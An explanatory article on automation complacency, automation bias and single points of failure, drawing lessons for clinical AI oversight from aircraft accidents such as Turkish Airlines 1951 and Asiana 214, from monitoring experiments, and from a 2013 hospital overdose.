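# Automation Complacency and Single Points of Failure: Lessons from Aviation for Clinical AI

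## One faulty altimeter and a crew that did not notice

Automation complacency is the habit of monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so that people miss its failures or notice them late. A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone defeats a safety function or causes harm. Engineers and psychologists studied both problems in aircraft and industrial plants long before hospitals began using artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans. Most of the aircraft systems they studied are conventional automation without AI. The two problems combine when a designer leaves out a second instrument or computer because a person is there to watch the first.

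Automation complacency and a single point of failure combined on 25 February 2009, when Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam Schiphol Airport. The crash killed five passengers and four crew members, including all three pilots, and injured another 120 of the 135 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board's official report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), traces the crash to a height reading of minus eight feet.

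### From a wrong height to idle engines

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height above the ground by timing a radio signal to the ground and back. The 737-800 has two, left and right, each with its own antennas and computer. The autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to control engine power, normally used the height reading from the left one. On this flight, the left altimeter began giving wrong readings soon after take-off, at about 400 feet. The right one read correctly during the approach.

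The autothrottle uses height readings because it has a landing mode called "retard flare", which pulls both engines back to idle just before the wheels touch. Four conditions together trigger it: a radio height below 27 feet, flaps beyond 12.5 degrees, an autothrottle mode that controls speed, and an aircraft that is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to one. A reading of minus eight feet met the first condition while the aircraft was still at 2,000 feet, and the aircraft met the other three during the approach.

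Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up late, about 5.5 nautical miles from the runway and still at 2,000 feet. That put it above the glide path, the sloping track to the runway marked by a radio beam, so the crew had to lose height and speed at the same time. They had already lowered the landing gear and extended the flaps. When they selected a steeper descent, the aircraft left altitude hold, the last condition was met, and the engines went to idle. The autopilot was using the correct height from the right altimeter. As the speed dropped, it raised the nose to keep the aircraft on the glide path.

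| Local time | Height | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 ft | 175 knots | Aircraft lines up with the runway, above the glide path |
| By 10:24:23 | Leaving 2,000 ft | 168 knots | Crew selects the descent; autothrottle enters its landing mode |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 ft | 169 knots | Aircraft joins the glide path |
| 10:25:10 | 900 ft | 158 knots | Crew sets the flaps for landing, then a target speed of 144 knots |
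| 10:25:23 | 750 ft | 144 knots | Speed falls through the target and keeps falling |
| 10:25:47 | 460 ft | 107 knots | Stall warning starts |
| 10:25:56 | About 350 ft | – | Thrust levers reach full power |
| 10:26:02 | Ground | – | Flight recording ends |

The stall warning on a 737 is a stick shaker, which vibrates the control columns when the wings are close to losing their lift. Someone, probably the first officer, pushed the thrust levers forward within a second of the warning. Then the captain took over the controls, the push stopped halfway, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle because it was still in its landing mode. One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle three seconds after the warning began, but the levers stayed at idle for several more seconds. By the time full power came, the aircraft had stalled, and a stalled 737 needs roughly 500 to 800 feet to recover.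 Simulator tests showed that immediate full thrust would have saved the flight.

### Why one instrument could do this

The accident raises two separate questions: how a single bad reading could take away engine power, and why three pilots did not catch it. The first has a fairly exact answer.

Each altimeter's computer labelled every height it sent out. "Normal" meant the reading was usable, "fail warn" meant the computer had detected a fault, and "non computed data" meant the signal was too weak to use, as it is on every flight at cruising height. A "fail warn" on the left side would have switched the autothrottle to the right altimeter and put a warning on the captain's display. But the left computer labelled its reading of minus eight feet "normal", so neither happened. Minus eight is physically impossible, since even an aircraft on the ground gives readings no lower than minus six, but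 it was within the range the system accepted.

A safety function is a task, performed by a person or a machine, that is meant to prevent or detect a dangerous condition. Keeping an aircraft fast enough to stay in the air is one example. A channel is one complete path from a measurement, through processing, to an action or a warning. Redundancy means having more than one channel that can perform or check the same function. The 737 had redundancy in its altimeters, but it controlled engine thrust through one channel at a time and used the spare only if the first channel diagnosed its own fault.

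That arrangement copes well with a failure that triggers a warning or stops the output. It does nothing against a silent failure, in which a component gives a wrong output that looks right. A spare instrument helps against silent failure only if something compares the two. Boeing introduced such a comparison in later software, which let the landing mode start only if the two altimeters agreed to within 20 feet. A disagreement does not show which altimeter is wrong, but that information is not needed to keep the engines from idling. New aircraft had the software from 2006. About 1,200 older ones, including the one that crashed, could not use it because their autothrottle came from a different manufacturer. The Dutch Safety Board also found in tests that the unwanted landing mode could sometimes still occur with the new software.

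Turkish Airlines had been raising altimeter problems with Boeing since 2001. Data from the accident aircraft showed incorrect radio height readings 148 times in 1,143 flights over ten months, but pilots had reported only a few of them. Investigators never found a single cause.

In 2004 Boeing's Safety Review Board discussed two approaches from the year before in which negative altimeter readings had triggered the landing mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that there was no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in and recover. Regulators used similar reasoning in certification. No aircraft system could be approved under a strict rule that a failing system must not affect another, so they accepted a timely and unambiguous warning to the crew instead, which in effect made the crew the backup.

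### Why three pilots did not catch it

The crew knew something was wrong with an altimeter. A false landing-gear warning had sounded several times during the descent, and the captain had remarked "radio altimeter". A third pilot, the safety pilot, was in the cockpit to watch over the first officer, who was new to the aircraft type and flying under the captain's instruction. The safety pilot mentioned an altimeter failure 71 seconds before the stall warning.

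None of the crew could have known that the left altimeter controlled the thrust. The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat with the right-hand autopilot, and Boeing's manuals gave pilots good reason to think that this made the left altimeter irrelevant. The altimeter's link to the autothrottle was left over from the original 737, whose designers gave priority to the captain's side, and no pilot manual or course explained it.

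Still, the pilots could have caught the problem without diagnosing the altimeter, because the display in front of each of them showed the speed. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, which the Board commissioned, divided the 100 seconds of slowing down into two parts. For the first 70 seconds, idle engines and falling speed were what the crew wanted. In the last 30, they would have had to notice that the speed had not stopped falling and that the autothrottle had not changed mode. Dekker called these non-events and cited research showing that people are much worse at detecting a missing change than a change.

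The Board put the two parts at about 75 and 25 seconds and explained the first in much the same way. It was less sure about the second, saying it was "not clear" why the crew missed the loss of speed. It noted that both pilots were working through a landing checklist that was running late, and that the safety pilot was telling the cabin crew to sit down. The displays were also little help, because "RETARD" appeared for both the landing mode and an ordinary descent mode, and a moving strip of numbers takes more effort to read than the needle of an old round speed dial.

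The non-event argument does not cover the whole half minute, because there were visible changes towards the end. The nose rose to about ten degrees, well above the usual attitude for an approach, and the box around the airspeed flashed amber for the last nine seconds before the stall warning. The crew could also have avoided the danger earlier, since Turkish Airlines required crews in such weather to abandon any landing that was not fully set up by 1,000 feet, and this one was not.

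The Board listed the failure to monitor airspeed among the causes. Dekker emphasized the design. In his view, Boeing's advice after the accident, that crews should watch their instruments carefully, would "leave a single-failure pathway in place". These positions are compatible, since a more watchful crew would very likely have saved flight 1951, but the same fault would have remained a risk to later flights. According to *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*, the Board published Dekker's study only after more than ten years, a day after The New York Times had reported its findings. By then the newspaper was linking those findings to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which Boeing, in a statement carried by the NZ Herald, said involved "fundamentally different system inputs and phases of flight".

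It is hard to say whether this was complacency. The pilots monitored the speed less than the stakes warranted, and the Board suspected that they relied heavily on the automation. But they were also busy with a checklist that should have been done earlier in the approach. A cockpit recording cannot show how much of the lapse came from trust in the autothrottle and how much from the checklist.

### From operator to monitor

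Twenty-six years before the crash, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why people in this position do badly. She was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and so automate what they can. The operator is left with the tasks designers cannot automate, which are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

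The first job is limited by how long people can pay attention. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about thirty minutes on a display that hardly ever changed. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but she argued that operators will not notice when the alarm fails if the system has been running acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help much either, because people can write numbers down without noticing what the numbers are.

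The company installed the machine because it does the task better than a person, but now asks a person to judge whether the machine is doing the task properly. When a computer weighs too many factors too quickly for anyone to follow, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

On flight 1951 the result looked acceptable for a long time because the autopilot raised the nose to hold the aircraft on the glide path while its speed fell. Bainbridge had warned of something very close to this, that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until the trend is beyond control. She proposed that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

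The second job, taking over, tends to come when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. The captain of flight 1951 had only a few seconds to take over at 460 feet, with an autothrottle that pulled the thrust levers back.

Bainbridge presented little data of her own, and some of her argument fits the crash better than the rest. The half-hour limit concerns long, dull watches, whereas the decisive lapse at Schiphol lasted 24 seconds in a crowded cockpit. Her point about systems that have worked well for a long time fits better, and it is the one that later monitoring experiments tested.

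That argument applies whether the machine runs a simple control law, a fixed rule that turns measurements into commands, like the one that idled the engines, or a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from training examples and stores it in many numerical weights. However, engineers can usually list a control law's failure conditions in advance. Anyone who reads the four conditions for "retard flare" can work out that a false low height on an approach may idle the engines far above the runway. There is no such list for a neural network that reads chest X-rays, and its developers learn which images it gets wrong largely by testing it on images.

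Even for the simpler machine, engineers do not always identify every way it can fail. The official calculation of the altimeter's failure rate left out the way its computer, antennas and cables could affect one another. Even when engineers have identified a failure condition, somebody still has to act on it. Boeing considered this one in 2004, with two real cases, and left it to the pilots to handle.

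## Automation complacency: checking too little

The word "complacency" makes it harder to judge the crew of flight 1951. In aviation, it first referred to a state of mind. In 1976 the analysts behind NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from pilots and controllers, used it to mean self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) quoted that definition in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* and remarked that the term was still poorly defined.

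An analyst can tell from an incident report that a crew missed something, but can only guess whether the crew was self-satisfied at the time.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, use a definition of complacency that does not depend on mood. A person monitoring an automated system is complacent when they check it less often than some standard or optimal rate and the system performs observably worse as a result. Researchers can therefore measure complacency, provided they know the right rate of checking. Most of the disagreement described below arises from that condition.

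### Three tasks at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of the effect. Volunteers used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer, with three tasks on the screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and they pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. The third task was to look after four gauges, and an automatic system handled most of it.

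Parasuraman and colleagues described the gauge task in their 1992 report for the US Navy. Sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one of the pointers shifted away from the middle of its scale. Usually the automation detected the shift, lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the volunteer had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. Like the altimeter on flight 1951, the system gave no sign that anything was wrong, although the raw reading was clearly visible.

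The groups differed in how reliable the automation was and whether its reliability stayed constant. For some of the 24 volunteers, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every ten-minute block. For others, it caught 9 of 16 in every block (56%, though some later accounts give 52%). For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

Volunteers whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose automation varied in reliability. The gap was small at first and clear after about 20 minutes. Both groups worked without automation for the last 20 minutes of the experiment. The constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up.

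Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". On this account, people who meet a device that behaves the same way every time settle early on a view of how it works and stop revising it, which they would not do if its behavior kept changing.

Averaged over the experiment, the automation with changing reliability missed 4.5 of the 16 malfunctions in each block, and the volunteers monitoring it caught all but about 0.8 of those. The automation with a constant reliability of 87.5% missed only two per block. If the volunteers monitoring it caught a third of those, as the constant-reliability volunteers did overall, about 1.3 went undetected. On that estimate, fewer malfunctions went undetected with the less reliable automation because the volunteers monitoring it were more attentive.

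People monitored automation of constant reliability about as badly when it caught 87.5% of malfunctions as when it caught 56%, with no significant difference between the two. This is odd, because a system that misses nearly half of all malfunctions hardly deserves trust. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), other researchers have since found that people do catch more failures when reliability is lower, though still fewer than people who do the whole task by hand.

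The instructions may explain some of this. The researchers told volunteers to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, but also told them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it. To some extent, the volunteers did as they were told. Missing a malfunction also had no consequences in the simulation, because a missed malfunction cleared itself after ten seconds. This weakens the experiment as evidence of carelessness, but less so as evidence of what happens at work, where people with an automated aid usually have other things to do and often got the aid for that reason.

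In a second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task. People detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability no longer made a difference. This suggests that people could see the failures but missed them when another task also needed their attention.

### Boredom and fatigue

This makes complacency almost the opposite of the fading attention that Bainbridge described on long, dull watches. Attention can fade that way without any automation. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that this decline affects everyone, whatever their expertise or motivation, including military personnel and experienced meditators.

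An earlier experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration separates these things fairly well, although it did not find the effect it was designed to detect. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced such pairs. The aid did not announce two of them, one early in the session and one near the end.

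Students with the aid missed those pairs about as often as students who had searched unaided throughout, although the researchers had expected them to come to depend on the aid and miss more. With the aid, students caught 35 of the 40 conflicts the aid missed (20 students, two each), and without it they caught 36 of the same 40. Every student in both groups caught the early one.

Boredom roughly doubled over the two hours, from about 3 to 6 on a nine-point scale, and it rose just as much without the aid as with it. Students working unaided also took longer to find matching altitudes as time went on, about 20 seconds in the first hour and 30 in the second. These students had no automation to be complacent about, so their boredom and declining vigilance were not automation complacency.

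The null result doesn't rule out an effect, because with 20 people in each group the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Students with the aid were also slower to notice its first failure, taking 28 seconds on average, against 14 seconds for students without it. By the second failure the gap had almost disappeared. Under the three-part definition, late detection counts as an effect on performance, so the delay at the first failure is weak evidence for complacency, even though nobody missed the failure.

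Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students stayed alert because they had heard that backing up the computer was an important part of their job. The students also had little else to do, whereas the 1993 volunteers had a joystick and fuel tanks to attend to. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the field and concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and found that simple practice does not remove it.

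### One failure, and where people look

The automation in the 1993 study failed every few minutes, which no airline would accept, so its figures are weak evidence of how people behave when failures are rare. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once in a session. Fewer people noticed the failure when they were also doing the other tasks than when they were only monitoring, and fewer noticed it late in the session than early on. The second result suggests that complacency can add to the usual decline in vigilance over time.

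Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the aid when it worked, but when it missed a conflict, they were worse at finding that conflict than when they worked without it. Eye-movement recordings showed that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who found it.

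Duley and colleagues (1997) tested a simple remedy, which was to put the automated display where people were already looking. They moved the gauges to the middle of the screen, on top of the joystick task, so that anyone steering the target had the pointers in view. People still missed the automation's failures. Merritt and colleagues cite a second study in which a central position also didn't help, and conclude that complacency depends on what people pay attention to, not just on where they look.

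A camera used to verify monitoring can provide good evidence that a person is not checking a display if it records too few glances, but recording enough glances is not good evidence that the person is checking it.

### Trust is a poor predictor

Some studies have found that people who report more trust in a machine monitor it less well, but the measured link is weak. This may be because people can be too busy to check a machine even when they distrust it.

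Since the early 1990s, researchers have used a questionnaire to identify people prone to complacency. It is largely about trust, with items such as whether the respondent feels safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new questions about managing work and monitoring at the same time, and gave them to 475 people online along with the old scale and a measure of general trust in machines. They then described situations with a heavy workload and asked how often each person would check the automation.

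People's answers about monitoring predicted how much checking they said they would do, and added information that neither the old scale nor the trust measure provided. The correlation was 0.42 in absolute value, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Even that overstates how well the questionnaire predicts actual checking, because it compares what people say about their habits with what they say they would do, and nobody in the study had a machine to monitor.

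### Asiana 214

A second accident shows how the three-part definition works outside the laboratory. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 carrying 307 people, hit the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco in clear weather. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated, counted three deaths, all passengers. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) gives four.

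The aircraft was too high on the approach, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which in that mode put the autothrottle on hold. The crew did not realise that the autothrottle was no longer controlling the speed. The speed reached its target of 137 knots at about 500 feet and kept falling, to about 103 knots just before impact. The crew became aware of the problem at around 200 feet but did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late.

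On flight 214, as on flight 1951, the engines were idling while the pilots assumed that the autothrottle was controlling the speed. But on flight 214 no instrument was faulty, and the autothrottle worked as its designers intended. The case still meets all three parts of the working definition, which does not require a fault. The crew were supposed to be monitoring an automated system. They fell short of a standard that did not depend on hindsight, because the airline required crews to abandon any approach that was not stable by 500 feet, and at that height the engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending much too fast. The observable effect was the crash.

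So flight 214 counts as complacency, but it is less clear what we learn by calling it that. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, a higher workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Ong and colleagues mention only the last, writing that the pilots relied fully on the automation to monitor the speed. The behaviour fits the definition whichever of the four mattered most, but each would need a different remedy. A rested crew, for example, might have noticed the falling speed with the same autothrottle.

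### The charge that complacency explains nothing

Dekker, who wrote the human factors study of flight 1951, had made a general objection of this kind some years earlier. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific one. They argued that the term replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that it cannot be falsified, and that people apply it to situations it does not fit.

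The most serious objection to complacency as an explanation is that it cannot be falsified. Suppose an investigator concludes that a crew was complacent because they missed a loss of speed, and then explains the missed loss of speed by their complacency. No observation could count against that explanation, because it only restates the event. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to describe how people perform instead of inferring their states of mind.

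Twenty years later, in *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extended the complaint to the whole discipline, which they think treats people as components of a work system. That criticism applies not only to vocabulary but also to Boeing's reliance on the crew as the backup for a 737's altimeter.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that the critics had ignored a large body of experiments. They mainly defended three related concepts: trust, mental workload and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. They argued that such concepts are falsifiable, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires and distinguish them from performance. Their defence supports the concept of complacency only to the extent that researchers can measure complacency separately from the accidents it is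 supposed to explain.

The 1993 experiment goes some way towards that. It tested the predictions that steady automation would produce worse monitoring than changing automation and that the difference would grow with time. Either prediction could have been wrong. But the experiment measured missed failures rather than checking, and people can miss a failure for reasons other than checking too little.

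### How much checking is enough?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue in *Attention and Complacency* that missing a failure does not show that a person was complacent. Someone monitoring several things cannot look at all of them at once, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes miss a failure. When one of those things rarely fails, it makes sense to check it rarely. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal observer would have looked and then find that the person looked less often.

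Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, attempted that for the kind of flight simulation used in 1993. They built a model that rates the efficiency of each way of dividing attention between the tasks, and applied it to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient with time. Growing complacency should have made their monitoring worse.

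Surprisingly, the model's best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. This is hard to reconcile with the intuition behind Moray and Inagaki's argument, that reliable systems need fewer checks. An "optimal" rate of checking depends heavily on what the modeller counts as a cost.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) partly avoided this problem by choosing a task in which the right amount of checking is easier to define. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Each fault had a set of readings that a person would need to check to confirm the diagnosis. The researchers recorded which readings participants opened and compared them with that set.

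Participants checked too little by this standard. Those who acted on a wrong diagnosis, a commission error, tended to have checked least, although some who checked little did not make this error. People checked more when their training had exposed them to some of the aid's failures. In a related experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found that people who had experienced missed alarms became warier of the alarms but not of the diagnoses.

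This is the best answer to the charge that complacency is a folk model, because the researchers could observe insufficient checking before anything had gone wrong, and could also have found that people checked enough. It only partly answers Moray and Inagaki, because the standard was complete verification of every diagnosis, and a person with other work to do might reasonably decide that checking a good aid so thoroughly is not worth the time.

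### The price of rational neglect

A small calculation shows the limits of that defence. Suppose that checking one output of an automated aid takes 1 unit of effort, that a check catches 80% of failures, and that a missed failure does harm equivalent to 1,000 units of effort. If the aid fails with probability *p*, a check prevents 0.8 × 1,000 × *p* = 800*p* units of harm on average. Checking is therefore worth the effort only when *p* is greater than 1 in 800.

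| Aid fails once in | Failures per 100,000 cases | Get through with checking | Get through without | Total cost with checking | Total cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 250 | 50 | 250 | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| 800 | 125 | 25 | 125 | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 102,000 | 10,000 |

At a failure rate of exactly 1 in 800, checking and not checking have the same total cost, so a rational monitor has no reason to prefer either. The choice matters a great deal to the people affected, because 25 failures get through with checking and 125 without.

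Improving the aid can make things worse for those people. Suppose engineers reduce its failure rate from 1 in 400 to 1 in 1,000. At the old rate, checking was worth the effort, and 50 failures per 100,000 cases got through. At the new rate, the monitor sensibly stops checking because it is no longer worth the effort, and 100 failures get through, twice as many as before, although nobody has been careless. The combined burden of checking and failures still falls from 150,000 to 100,000, entirely because the monitor spends less effort.

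The example assumes that whoever does the checking bears the full loss from a missed failure. If a missed failure is a loss of 1,000 to the patient but only 100 to the person at the screen, checking is no longer worth that person's effort once failures are rarer than 1 in 80. Not checking is then rational for that person, even though the patient needs far more checking. Complacency is defined here relative to what the stakes warrant, and those have to include the stakes for everyone affected.

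It also assumes that the monitor knows the failure rate. Someone who has not yet seen the aid fail needs about 2,400 consecutive fault-free cases, all checked well enough that they would have noticed a failure, to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 800. Unchecked cases also seem fault-free, so a person who has stopped checking keeps seeing apparent evidence that checking is unnecessary. Unreported failures mislead in the same way. The altimeters of flight 1951 were much less reliable than they appeared from the pilots' reports.

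Moray and Inagaki are right, then, that a person who rarely checks is not necessarily at fault. But if a designer has counted on that person to catch 80% of failures, the outcome is the same whether they stopped checking out of laziness or after a sound calculation.

### Very reliable aids

Recent writers on AI oversight have run into the same problem when asking why a person and a good machine together often do worse than expected. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human overseers can miss an AI system's wrong outputs and can also introduce errors of their own. Their most demanding standard for oversight is synergy, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

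As an AI system becomes more accurate, it gets harder for a human reviewer to improve on its results. If a system reads 10,000 scans and gets 100 wrong, a reviewer who corrects 80 of those errors is doing well. But if the same reviewer also overrules 2% of the 9,900 correct readings, that adds 198 new errors, for a total of 218 wrong readings instead of the system's original 100. These numbers are only illustrative, but with a very reliable system there are few errors to correct and many correct readings that a reviewer could overrule by mistake.

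A reviewer who notices this pattern will learn to overrule the machine less often. Average accuracy will rise, and the change will look like an improvement in every routine statistic. But unless the reviewer can tell the machine's errors from its correct answers, overruling it less also means correcting fewer of the 100 errors the reviewer was there to catch.

The arrangement then depends on the machine staying as reliable as it was. Tan and colleagues consider automation that gets worse without warning, so that the operator has to infer the change from a few scattered errors while doing the task. They note that a record of high reliability may have relaxed the operator's monitoring by then. Suppose an aid that used to fail once in 1,000 cases begins to fail once in 100. Someone who checks every case and catches 80% of failures will, on average, find one after 125 cases. Someone who has sensibly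 cut back to checking one case in 50 will need about 6,250 cases, and by then the aid will have failed more than 60 times.

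## Automation bias: letting the machine's answer stand in for one's own

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Checking an aid does little good if the person accepts its answer regardless of what the check shows. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who established the term in the 1990s, divided the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which a person fails to act on a problem because the automation did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong automated advice although contrary evidence was available.

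Omission errors overlap heavily with complacency. A volunteer in the 1993 flight simulation who missed a drifting pointer while the "OK" light stayed on had checked the gauges too little and relied on the light instead. Some commission errors overlap too, as when people in Bahner and colleagues' simulated plant followed a wrong diagnosis after checking few readings.

Complacency concerns how much a person checks the machine, while automation bias concerns how much weight the person gives its output when making a decision. The pilots of flight 214 monitored the autothrottle too little, but it gave them no advice to follow or reject. A person can also check everything the machine does and still give its output too much weight.

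In *Performance Consequences of Automated Aids in Supervisory Control*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2008) studied operators of a simulated plant who had an automated aid to diagnose its faults. Some operators opened every reading they needed to test the aid's diagnosis, then accepted the diagnosis even though the readings contradicted it. These operators were not complacent if complacency means failing to verify the diagnosis completely.

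They may have looked at the numbers without taking them in, as Bainbridge thought people do when they keep a log. Or they may have noticed the conflict and decided the aid was more likely to be right. A record of which readings someone opened cannot show which of these happened.

Siding with the aid is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an aid is right in 95% of cases, and a certain reading contradicts it in 90% of the cases it gets wrong and, by chance, in 5% of the cases it gets right. In 1,000 cases, the reading will contradict the aid 45 times when the aid is wrong and about 48 times when it is right, so someone with no other evidence could defend either choice. The operators in the simulated plant did not have this excuse, because their readings were enough to determine whether the aid was right. Doctors often have weaker evidence, which makes it harder to show that a doctor who followed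 wrong advice was biased.

### In the cockpit

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reports a NASA simulator study in which professional airline crews faced an engine emergency. Some crews had a paper checklist, and others had an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft. The electronic checklist pointed towards shutting down one engine, although the ordinary engine instruments showed that the other was in worse condition. Of the crews with the electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with paper. The electronic-checklist crews also discussed less information before deciding. Each group contained only a few crews, so the percentages are rough.

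In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) went on to test individual airline pilots who had experience of highly automated aircraft. During the simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed without a warning, for instance by not carrying out a heading change the pilot had entered. The pilots missed 55% of these failures.

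The same pilots also received a false message that an engine was on fire. Every pilot shut the engine down, although no other instrument showed signs of a fire and they had indicated in a questionnaire that a message alone would not be enough to diagnose one. They had good reason to take the message seriously, since a real fire can destroy the plane, an airliner can usually fly on one engine, and pilots train to respond to fire warnings quickly.

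Afterwards, 67% of them recalled at least one confirming sign that had not been there. These pilots apparently believed they had weighed several pieces of evidence when they had only one. If that is common, people's own accounts are a poor guide to how much they relied on a machine, and crews will tell accident investigators about checks that never happened.

The 1998 experiment had no group of pilots flying without the automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) supplied that comparison in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, using students instead of pilots. The students flew a simple simulation and had to respond to events shown on gauges. Some also had a computer aid that announced the events and was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed about 3% of the same events using the same gauges.

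Thackray and Touchstone found no such gap on their radar task. The students in the 1999 experiment had several tasks competing for their attention, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had airline pilots fly a simulator through icing conditions with correct advice, wrong advice or no advice from an automated aid. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses, and a pilot has little time to work out which it is. The aid either identified the problem or recommended a response. Pilots stalled in 30% of encounters without the aid, 18% when its advice was correct and 89% when its advice was wrong.

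Correct advice therefore reduced the stall rate by 12 percentage points and wrong advice raised it by 59, so one wrong recommendation cancelled the benefit of about five correct ones. On these figures, the aid prevents more stalls than it causes if it is wrong in fewer than about 17% of encounters. Most engineers would consider that an easy target, but an aid that met it comfortably would still make stalls much more likely for the pilots who received its wrong advice.

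### A 39-fold overdose

Like those cockpit aids, the hospital systems involved in a 2013 overdose at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) Medical Center did not use AI. The physician Robert Wachter reconstructed the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015). A 16-year-old patient took one antibiotic tablet twice a day at home and was due to continue it in hospital. Each tablet contained 160 milligrams of the ingredient that doctors use to set the dose.

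The patient weighed 38.6 kilograms, and the hospital required doctors to order doses by weight for anyone under 40 kilograms. The doctor ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram, which the computer converted to 193 milligrams. No tablet came in that size. A pharmacist noticed that the nearest available tablet differed from the order by more than the 5% that hospital rules allowed, and asked the doctor to re-enter the order as 160 milligrams.

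The doctor typed "160", but the entry screen was still set to milligrams per kilogram. The computer multiplied 160 by the patient's weight and produced an order for about 6,200 milligrams, or 38½ tablets. The Incidental Economist's *Our safer, yet imperfect, automated systems* calls this a mode error and compares it to typing with caps lock on. The crew of flight 214 made the same kind of mistake when they did not realise the autothrottle was on hold.

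The computer detected the overdose and alerted the doctor, who saw many alerts that did not matter and dismissed this one. The order then went back to the pharmacist, who also dismissed an alert, believing the order had been corrected. According to Wachter, pharmacists at the hospital got alerts on nearly half of all medication orders.

Next, a robot in the pharmacy picked and packed the tablets. It could not judge whether 38½ was a sensible number, as a technician counting by hand might have. The packets went to a nurse working that night on an unfamiliar ward. The nurse thought the dose was strange and scanned the barcodes, and the computer confirmed that the drug and the amount matched the order. The nurse gave the tablets to the patient, who swallowed them. Some hours later the patient had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

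| Step | Who or what handled the order | Why it went through |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Doctor | Typed the right number in the wrong unit |
| First alert | Doctor | Dismissed a correct warning |
| Second alert | Pharmacist | Dismissed a correct warning, expecting a corrected order |
| Packing | Robot | Filled the order exactly |
| Bedside | Nurse and barcode scanner | Scanner confirmed a match with the order |

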